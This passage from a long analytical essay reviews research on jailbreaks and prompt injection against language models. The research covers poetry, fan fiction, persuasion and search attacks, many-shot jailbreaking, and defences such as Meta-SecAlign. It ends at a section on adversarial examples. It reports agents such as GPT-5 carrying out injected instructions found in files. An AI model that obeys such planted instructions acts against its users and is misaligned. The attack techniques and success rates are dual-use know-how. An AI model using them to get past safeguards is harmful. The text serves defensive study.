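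Style still affected results on HarmBench, where fearful, curious and compassionate requests succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, compared with less than 3% for passive-aggressive, scolding and threatening ones. Panda and Rai suggest that models learn from ordinary text to help people who are courteous, curious or distressed. That would be a case of competing objectives, but the models' refusal examples may also have contained more hostile requests than friendly ones.

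Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled request in a neutral style before the model saw it. On HarmBench this lowered the average success rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, about the level of the plain requests. They take this as causal evidence that style was responsible. But on JailbreakHub the rate after neutralizing was 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the original requests, which had no added style to remove. The neutral rewrites must have removed something else, perhaps parts of the request itself. Panda and Rai did not test attackers who knew about the neutralizing step and wrote their requests to get around it.

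GPT-4.1's verdicts matched human verdicts on 92.5% of 400 replies. These replies seem to answer the plain HarmBench requests, so the check does not show how well GPT-4.1 judged replies to the styled requests.

### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 models from nine companies. They wrote 20 poems by hand, each ending in a harmful instruction, and got unsafe replies 62% of the time. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark into verse. With one try at each, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the original prose to 43.1% for the poems. Three open models judged the replies by majority vote, and five people checked 600 of them.

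The effect varied widely between companies, although the paper's title calls it "universal". The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% on DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% on Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% on OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 2.3% to 0.6%. Refusal training therefore does not inevitably fail on requests written in verse.

Larger models in the GPT-5 family answered more of the harmful poems, with rates of 1.5% for GPT-5-nano, 3.7% for GPT-5-mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may not have understood the requests in the poems. If so, their rates could rise as small models improve.

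The poems changed more than the style of the requests. A later paper from the same group includes the instructions given to DeepSeek-R1 for turning the same benchmark into verse, which were to mask the original request and make the poem ask for practical guidance. Prose written to those instructions might also have succeeded more often than the original requests, but neither paper tested this. The effect of verse in the handwritten poems is also hard to judge, because there is no matching prose figure for the 62%.

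### Fan fiction and folktales

In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 290 harmful requests as a request for a short scene in one of twelve kinds of fan fiction, such as screenplays and diaries. On average, eight models gave harmful replies to 73.1% of the rewritten requests. The paper compares this with 27.8% for six older attack templates, not with the rate for plain requests.

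Fan fiction prompts are long, so the researchers also had the language model rewrite the older templates to a similar length. On the same model, the fan fiction rate was on average 3.11 times the rate for the original templates and 2.21 times the rate for the rewritten ones. Length, or the better writing in the rewritten templates, therefore explains part of the gap.

One of the lengthened templates, which also tells a vivid story, did nearly as well as fan fiction. It succeeded on 66% of HarmBench requests and 72% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 74% and 72% for fan fiction. Much of the average gap therefore comes from the weaker templates, and a good story may work about as well without fan fiction.

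Luo and colleagues conclude that register drives the effect, but they also changed the situation, because someone who asks for a scene is asking for fiction. A writer may legitimately want a character to do something terrible, and a model can often write the scene without giving usable instructions. It was hard to judge whether a reply gave any. The success rate ranged from about 53% to 69% depending on which of the four judge models was used, and the researchers counted a reply as harmful if at least two judges rated it harmful.

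In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short science-fiction tales containing harmful material and asked models to analyse the plots using a scheme that the folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for folktales. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models. OpenAI's three GPT-5 models had resisted verse, giving unsafe replies to at most 10% of the handwritten poems, but the tales succeeded on the company's models between 35% and 57% of the time.

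The models' refusal training seems to cover one unusual form of request but not another. However, the analysis task looked legitimate and required the models to repeat the harmful material, so competing objectives could also explain the result. The published results don't include a rate for the same requests in plain prose, so they can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of the task.

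### Testing the explanations inside a model

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied what makes the verse attack work. They used one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe replies to 46.9% of the benchmark's requests in verse and 10.4% of those in prose.

The researchers took 30 pairs, each made up of a poem that had drawn an unsafe reply and a prose version that the model had refused. They removed one poetic device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. No single device was necessary or sufficient for an unsafe reply, and on average each change reversed the outcome in only about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme made the model refuse five of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme made it reply unsafely to seven of the 30 prose versions. In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced explicit words with others that rhymed, and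 they attribute the unsafe replies to the loss of the explicit words.

Vocabulary had a more consistent effect. When the researchers put the explicit harmful terms back into the poems, the model refused them more often, and when they took the terms out of the prose, it refused less often. This suggests that Qwen3-14B's refusals depend heavily on explicit words, which mismatched generalization would produce if the refusal examples mostly named the harm openly. But restoring the explicit words also makes a poem clearer, so even a model that judged only meaning would refuse it more often.

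Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights, which set how much each new word of the reply draws on each earlier word. They summarized the weights for each prompt in 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Classifiers trained to predict whether the reply would be unsafe were only about 66% accurate for verse and 67% for prose, compared with about 50% for guessing.

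The model therefore processed verse quite differently from prose, but these differences were little help in predicting whether it would refuse. A failure to recognize poetry does not explain why the attacks worked. However, the 72 numbers are averages over many layers and words, and attention is only one part of the computation. The information that determines a refusal could be in details lost in the averaging, or elsewhere in the network.

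The researchers conclude that poems succeed because they accumulate irregularities and use milder vocabulary. The fan fiction study casts some doubt on the role of accumulated irregularities. In a second experiment, fan fiction prompts succeeded 76.9% of the time by themselves and 60.1% when they also had to be in verse. Panda and Rai also found that GPT-4.1's natural-sounding rewrites did better than stiff templates on most models. Making text more unusual does not, by itself, seem to make it more effective.

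Instructions unrelated to safety can also make a model more or less vulnerable, depending on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message, using five alternatives that described ordinary personality traits. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to as much as 58%, and another's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Without an attack, none of the seven models answered a harmful request under any of the prompts.

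No personality trait was consistently safe or dangerous. A conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points but didn't raise that of another. If a trait worked only by making the model more willing to help, it should have strengthened both attacks, so competing objectives alone explain this result poorly. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalize unevenly across such settings. All seven models are several generations old, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones vary as much.

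### Fixed templates, persuasion and search on recent models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a report for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model wrote most of the attacks. The fixed methods applied six ready-made transformations, such as codes and role-play templates. For one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrote each request once, using human tactics such as an appeal to authority. In the two kinds of adaptive search, it revised its prompts based on the target's replies, either one prompt at a time or along several branches of a tree.

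| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search, one prompt at a time | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search, branching tree | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

For the tree search, an attempt is a whole search that may include many prompts, while for the fixed methods each of the six transformations counts as a separate attempt. Even if all 80 of the fixed methods' successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, those methods would still have worked on only about 1% of the requests. The one-prompt searches covered only some of the subjects, so their rates are less comparable.

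In each successful attack, a model had tailored the wording to the request. The results do not fully support Franco's broader conclusion that the remaining weakness lies in context and not in the form of the words, because the fixed methods included role-play and a request posing as an encyclopedia article, which also change the context but failed along with the codes. The results also do not show how these models respond to verse, which was not among the fixed methods.

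Fixed attack methods almost always fail, which fits mismatched generalization, since developers can add well-known codes and templates to the refusal examples. Competing objectives fits the finding that one-shot persuasion in ordinary prose succeeds. But a persuasive rewrite can also describe a false situation in which helping would be right. If the model believes that description, its mistake is about the facts rather than its priorities.

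Fable 5's advantage comes partly from returning empty replies. It returned some text for 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Counting only attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. For persuasion the gaps remained, with success rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. These comparisons are somewhat inexact because the models replied to different prompts. An empty reply protects against misuse as effectively as a refusal, but it is less useful to someone with a legitimate question.

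It is less clear that Fable 5.1 is worse than its predecessor at resisting persuasion. Franco attacked it with Qwen3.8-27B and the other two models with the older Qwen3-32B, so a more persuasive attacker could account for some of the rise in success rate from 0.42% to 7.63%. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates about equally, which did not happen. But a better writer might well help one-shot persuasion more than search, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on a single prompt, while a search can recover from a poor start. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain, and did not rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

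A scoring model first flagged possible successes, and then five judge models from different companies voted on them, with four votes needed to count a success. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the flagged replies and the most lenient 67%, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the voting rule. Attacks combining tree search and persuasion succeeded most often against Fable 5.1 (8.2%), followed by Opus 4.8 (5.8%). If one vote had been enough, the rate for Opus 4.8 would have been slightly higher than for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule.

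No one checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion, all of which the five judges had unanimously called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content. A tester who read only the first lines would have counted these replies as safe.

Success also depended on the subject of the request. Tree search got harmful cybersecurity replies from Opus 4.8 in 11.4% of attempts, but from the two Fable models in about 1%. On requests that endanger children, tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. On requests about crime and fraud, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7% between the same two models. The stronger attacker may explain some of this rise, but it can't easily explain the fall in tree search's success.

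## The argument that usefulness and vulnerability are one sensitivity

A false claim about the writer's situation can mislead a model only if the model would have responded to a true one. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of wording, and the general argument has three steps:

1. A language model is useful because it infers the task, the reader and the purpose from text, and adapts its reply to them.
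2. It usually cannot check who wrote the text or whether the text is true.
3. Whoever writes the text can therefore steer the inference, and the reply with it.

It is tempting to conclude that one and the same sensitivity makes models both useful and vulnerable. The first two steps are plausible, and the third follows wherever the reply depends on the inference. In the mixture formula, for example, jargon raises the probability of a technical answer by the same amount whether a doctor or an imitator uses it. But "the same sensitivity" can mean at least three things:

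- Shared features: attackers succeed by using the same features of text that help ordinary users, which attacks with unreadable strings put in doubt.
- Shared mechanism: the same computation inside the model produces both the useful responses and the ones that attackers exploit.
- Unavoidable cost: developers cannot make a model less responsive to attackers without making it less responsive to users.

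Even when a system's usefulness and vulnerability depend on the same features and the same mechanism, it can be possible to protect the system while reducing its usefulness only slightly. For example, a bank clerk who acts on customers' letters can be fooled by a forgery. The forged letter has the same letterhead and signature as a genuine one, and the clerk uses the same skills to read both. Yet the bank can stop many forgeries by requiring a phone call before any large payment, which delays honest customers by a few minutes.

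### Many-shot attacks and in-context learning

Users and attackers can both use in-context learning, so it is a good place to look for a shared mechanism. A user might give a model twenty product descriptions and ask for another in the same style. In a many-shot attack, the attacker gives the model invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds their own question at the end.

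In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and other models of the time. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The probability of a harmful reply rose with the number of examples *n* according to a power law:

average of −log *P*(harmful reply) ≈ *C* × *n*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *F*

Here *C* reflects how improbable the reply is at the start, *α* sets how quickly examples make it more probable, and *F* is a limit that more examples cannot overcome. The researchers found the same form of curve on harmless tasks, including tests of logic and general knowledge, and took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning have related mechanisms.

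The shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself, because repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty can also produce a power law without any learning from examples.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer harmful examples before they answered harmful questions, just as larger models learn many ordinary tasks from fewer examples. The choice of examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination did not make the model answer harmful questions about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as ones about deception. We would expect this if the model were making inferences from its context, because varied examples suggest an assistant that answers anything, while examples on one topic suggest only an assistant that answers questions on that topic.

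Anil and colleagues wrote that if the circuits behind the attack also support in-context learning in general, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging that ability. In a simplified model, they analysed two mechanisms that would produce such power laws, but they did not test whether either operates in a real language model.

### What fine-tuning did and did not change

Anil and colleagues also tracked the curve during safety training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised *C*, so a harmful reply became less likely when the prompt had no examples, but *α* stayed about the same. Training on many-shot attacks, with up to ten examples in each prompt and a harmless final reply, had the same result.

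The difference matters because of how many examples an attacker then needs. If *F* is zero, bringing the left side of the equation down to a level *t* takes

*n* = (*C*/*t*)<sup>1/*α*</sup>

examples. Suppose that *C*/*t* is 10 and *α* is 0.5, so the attacker needs 100. Doubling *C* raises this to 400, which a model with a long context window can easily accommodate. Halving *α* instead raises it to 10,000, and if *α* were zero no number of examples would help.

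Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offered an explanation for this pattern. They derived a curve from the assumption that a model uses Bayes' rule to weigh possible tasks. With two tasks, one harmful and one ordinary, their law implies that

odds of the harmful task after *n* examples = odds before × (*P*<sub>1</sub>/*P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*kn*</sup>

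where *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities of each example under the harmful and the ordinary task, and *k* sets how efficiently the model learns from examples.

Suppose the harmful task starts with a probability of 1%, *P*<sub>1</sub> is eight times *P*<sub>0</sub>, and *k* is 0.1. The harmful task becomes the more probable one after 23 examples. If safety training cuts its starting probability to one in a million, the attacker needs 67 examples, so a 10,000-fold reduction only about triples the length of the attack. Lowering the ratio *P*<sub>1</sub>/*P*<sub>0</sub> from 8 to 2 would also require 67 examples without changing the starting probability, and lowering it to 1 would make the examples useless.

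Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning reduced the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the unsafe task still came to dominate with enough examples. Anil and colleagues cite a more general result by Wolf and colleagues, who proved that if a model performs Bayesian inference over its context, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

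That assumption remains unproven for real models. Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and most differences in fit were not statistically significant. They therefore describe the Bayesian account only as compatible with how the models behave. The fitted starting probabilities usefully summarize the curves, but may not correspond to anything the model computes.

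Experiments by Arora and colleagues on small networks trained on artificial data also suggest that training can change more than the starting probability. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, lowered the probabilities that the networks gave to typical text from the unwanted tasks. It also lowered them for the task that the researchers wanted to keep, but they attribute this to a known flaw of the method, so it may not be an unavoidable effect of suppressing the unwanted tasks.

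### A flatter curve at little measured cost

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. These included ordinary conversations, number sequences to continue, and many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply. On most of their test sets, adding more harmful examples to the prompt no longer made a harmful reply more likely.

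In the longest attacks, with up to 48 examples, two judge models rated 54% to 79% of the original model's replies to harmful questions as appropriate, compared with at least 96% of the trained model's replies. In a test where the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, training raised the share of appropriate replies from about 4% to at least 97%.

The researchers then checked whether the new model was worse than the original in other ways. It was just as good at working out, from examples alone, that it should label digits as odd or even. It refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and its scores on a standard conversation test did not change significantly. In long, harmless conversations, however, judges preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the new model's 18% to 23% of the time, apparently because the new model explained less and used fewer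 lists.

These results are evidence against an unavoidable loss of usefulness, or at least a large one. But the odd-and-even task is similar to the number sequences used in training and unlike the attack. A closer test would be to give the model thirty lines of dialogue from a rude character and ask for one more, as a novelist might. Training a model not to continue a run of insults might make it worse at this task, which Ackerman and Panickssery did not test.

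It is also unclear why the researchers' training flattened the curve when the earlier training had not. They credit the attacks they included that disguised the markers of who is speaking. But their training attacks were also longer, with 8 to 65 examples instead of at most ten, and they used a different model. On one test set, the probability of a harmful reply still rose slightly as examples were added. The researchers estimated that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, which would take up about four times the 8,192 tokens the model can read at once. The training may therefore only have raised the number of examples the attack needs beyond what fits in this model's short context window.

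### Instruction following and prompt injection

If a stranger's email contains the sentence "Forward this to the accounts department", an assistant asked to summarize the email should mention the sentence but not act on it. A model trained to follow instructions may act on it anyway, which makes prompt injection possible. If the same mechanism leads a model to follow both its user's instructions and a stranger's, models that are better at following their users' instructions should also be more likely to follow a stranger's.

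*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared three Llama models and found that the most capable, Llama-3.3-70B, was the most vulnerable on every prompt injection benchmark. Ideally, the researchers would have given models of different sizes exactly the same post-training, but they could not afford that, so they used Meta's released models instead. With only three models, the most capable had a one-in-three chance of being the most vulnerable even if capability and vulnerability were unrelated. Agreement between benchmarks adds little evidence, because a model that follows injected instructions on one is likely to follow them on others.

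The same researchers trained models to resist injections. Each training example contained a user's instruction and, in a separate field marked as untrusted, data with a second instruction inserted. Training rewarded replying to the user over replying to the inserted instruction. This lowered the attack success rate for all three Llama models. The table compares Llama-3.3-70B without the training, with an earlier version of it called SecAlign, and with the revised version. The attack figures are the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded. On general instructions, a case counted as a success if any of six attack methods worked.

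| | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, tool use | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, general instructions | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, text optimized against the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Chen and colleagues traced much of the model's loss of usefulness under SecAlign to a flaw in the training data rather than to security itself. SecAlign had nearly always placed the inserted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. The revised version put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning. It also used the model's own replies as training targets instead of replies from an outdated model. The model completed 15.5% of the tool-use tasks with only one of these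 changes and 84.5% with both.

The improvement over the undefended model occurred only with Llama-3.3-70B, which often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in loops. The training lowered three other models' completion rates on tool-use tasks by one to two percentage points. For one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, the attack success rate on those tasks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

Another test suggests that some of the exploitable sensitivity was never useful. When asked to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B paraphrased them correctly only 19.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the defended model. Acting on a sentence that the user wants reworded is a mistake even without an attacker, so here the training both helped users and protected them.

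The last row of the table shows that an attacker who could use the model's internal calculations to optimize the inserted text still succeeded 47.1% of the time. The same kind of attack succeeded 20.7% of the time on the defended 8-billion-parameter model, so the more capable of these two models remained more vulnerable after training. The method also relies on the developer to mark which text is trusted, and it does not protect against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user.

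### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Studies from 2026 that cover more models show no consistent relation between capability and vulnerability. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that rank search results by inserting instructions into documents telling the model to prefer those documents. Larger models were usually more vulnerable, especially in the Gemma 3 family. The pattern was less regular in the Qwen3 family. In one comparison of two documents, its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the attacker's document 75% of the time, while the next-smallest chose it 3% of the time.

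Yin and colleagues also measured how far the attacks damaged the whole ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the attack. Gemma-3-1B's score did not fall, but it started at only 0.23, well below the 0.51 of a traditional keyword search. A low starting score leaves little room to fall, so part of the apparent link between capability and damage comes from the models' different starting scores.

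Flan-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters, is a more interesting exception. It ranked documents as well as Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 0.69. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B fell to an average of 0.28, while Flan-T5-XL stayed at about 0.70. A model can therefore be good at this task without being vulnerable to these attacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5-XL's architecture helps, because part of the network processes the whole input in both directions before the model generates any text. But even without an attack, Flan-T5-XL failed to produce a ranked list in the required format. It may have failed to follow the injected instructions partly because it is poor at following unfamiliar instructions in general, which would support the argument for a shared mechanism.

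Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as agents that carry out tasks such as debugging and file management by typing commands. Injected instructions appeared in files, program output and other material the agents encountered. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, according to a judge model. The table shows the rates for pairs of models from the same series.

| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
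|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12B) | 13.8% (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B) | 25.7% (32B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (GPT-5-Nano) | 26.3% (GPT-5) |

The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. It appears to rest on 16 models, which would make the 95% confidence interval roughly −0.7 to 0.25. The data therefore fit anything from a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be safer to a weak tendency for them to be less safe. Some low attack success rates are also misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

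A model's helpfulness can lead to a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94% of the attacked runs. Users rarely list every step, so an agent has to find some of them in the files it reads, and GPT-5 seems to have accepted too many of the instructions it found there.

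GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks as GPT-5 without an attack (92.5%), but attacks on it succeeded only 12.6% of the time. If protection always reduced usefulness, GPT-5.4 should have completed fewer tasks. An automatic check for concrete signs of harm found a smaller gap between the models (19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for GPT-5), and they may differ in ways that these tasks do not measure. Vulnerability also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers repeated attacks that had already succeeded, with the same models inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% succeeded again.

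### Looking for the mechanism inside the model

Comparisons of success rates can only hint at a shared mechanism. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the activations of small open models. They presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the command's role from the activations.

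The classifier could have learned to rely on quotation marks, so in the strictest test the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role. Given one real request and one command that was just data, the classifier still picked out the real request about 92% of the time on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only length, punctuation and similar features did little better than chance. These models therefore represent whether a command is an instruction or just data, even though they sometimes follow commands that are just data.

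Yu and colleagues next changed the activations along the direction that separated the two roles. In a test where Qwen-2.5-7B had to call one of six tools, this reduced its use of malicious inputs from 88.2% to 12.4%, while its accuracy on harmless inputs fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%. They could therefore suppress the part of the computation that the attack relied on while leaving the model's handling of harmless inputs mostly intact.

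In another experiment, however, Yu and colleagues took two genuine requests, one about the weather and one for a calculation, and swapped only the part of the activations that lay along the same direction. In the later layers, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Both requests were real instructions, so the direction must also carry information about what the model is going to do. The two functions seem to overlap but not to be identical. Directions that worked for one source of text, such as Slack messages, also worked poorly for others, which suggests that no single direction controls whether a model obeys injected text. Yu and colleagues mostly tested attackers who did not adapt to the edits.

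### Objections to the argument

The three steps show that attackers can exploit some useful responses to text, but not that every attack does so. The random capitals in the Best-of-N experiments gave the models almost no useful information, and a blank answer contains nothing that should lead a learned judge to approve it. Developers could remove sensitivities like these without making the models less useful.

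People are another counterexample to the idea that responsiveness always brings vulnerability. A doctor can speak gently to a frightened patient and still order the same test. The physicians tested by Gourabathina and colleagues were also steadier than most of the models when cases were reworded, though the researchers had selected cases with stable verdicts. But people's ability to adapt their manner while holding a decision fixed does not show that current training methods can produce a language model that does both reliably. People also have information that a model usually lacks, since the bank clerk can telephone the customer and a doctor can examine the patient.

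Even where usefulness and vulnerability share a mechanism, protecting a model may reduce its usefulness only slightly, because the defence can rely on the same ability. A warning in the prompt, for example, works only if the model follows instructions. Anil and colleagues found that adding warnings around a many-shot attack reduced its success rate from 61% to 2%, though they did not measure the effect on ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues told five models not to obey instructions found in the material they were given, which reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. The effect on ordinary usefulness varied widely, from one model that completed many more of its tasks to another that completed 17 percentage points fewer.

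Making a model less vulnerable unavoidably makes it less useful when a legitimate user and an attacker send it the same message and it has no other information. If a tenant and a burglar send identical messages about a locked door, any change that makes the model less likely to help the burglar makes it equally less likely to help the tenant. No training method can avoid this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two people. The argument is strongest here, but it doesn't apply when the messages differ or the model has another source of information. For example, software that fetches an email containing an injected instruction can label the text with its source. Even with the locked door, instead of giving full instructions or refusing, the model can suggest a locksmith who will ask for proof of address. This delays the tenant and is of little use to the burglar.

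## Unreadable adversarial strings: useful features or defects

Some jailbreaks add a string of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a person. A program finds the string by using the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace until a harmful reply becomes probable. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The string might contain patterns that also help the model with ordinary text, in which case the same features would make the model both useful and vulnerable. Or it might exploit an accidental defect in the model's weights that developers could repair without making the model less useful.

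This debate began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit real patterns in the training pictures.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

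average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change *δ* to each input:

average of the lowest *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation by changing the input slightly. Suppose that dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1, that a feature's usefulness is the average of its value times the correct label, and that an attacker may alter each pixel slightly. If ear shape averages 0.6 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.5, ear shape is robust. If a faint texture averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it to −0.4, the texture is useful but non-robust, and under attack it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns to use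 both features.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

To test whether real classifiers use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a classifier in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.
2. For each training picture, such as a dog, they chose a target class, such as "cat".
3. They altered the picture slightly until the classifier called it a cat. A person would still see a dog.
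4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new classifier labeled 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly. A normally trained classifier got 95.3% right, and guessing would get 10%.

In a second version, a fixed rule set the target class, so that dogs, for example, might always become cats. A classifier that relied on the visible animal would label every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to identify real cats.

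Shared non-robust features would also explain transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but the theory predicts this result. The researchers accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

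### Shortcuts and adversarial bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed another explanation for part of the result. The alterations may add faint traces of robust features, which the new classifier could learn from. In the version with random targets, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. They are less likely to explain the fixed-rule version, where a faint trace of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

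In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful beyond supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures. The earlier experiments had used only that kind of learning. Li and colleagues added three self-supervised methods, which need no labels and learn by tasks such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They trained networks on pictures designed to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. With the least successful method, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that the original pictures gave on CIFAR-10, and non-robust features gave 31%.

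Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. Their conclusion narrows the original claim but does not refute it, because a pattern that helps a classifier label new pictures correctly is useful to anyone who needs a classifier.

Some adversarial examples do not seem to use features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of a single classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment with examples of this kind that did not fool other copies of the classifier. The new classifier trained on these examples scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with a fixed rule, so it had learned almost nothing that helped with ordinary pictures.

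Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs. To identify such bugs, they trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and measured how far an alteration changed the copies' combined output. They divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the picture had changed class, while a score near 0 means the alteration works only on the classifier under attack.

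The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The last column is for a classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights that can change slightly without much loss of accuracy.

| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 255 | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
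| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary classifier therefore relied largely on bugs, and stronger ones on features. SAM reduced the share of bugs, but attackers still had to change pictures by the same average amount to manipulate the features. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM gave some protection against weak attacks without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures, so developers can repair some defects this way, at least in image classifiers.

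Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuous range. Their test assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data, so a flaw that every copy inherits from the network's design would count as a feature.

### Why images do not settle the case for text

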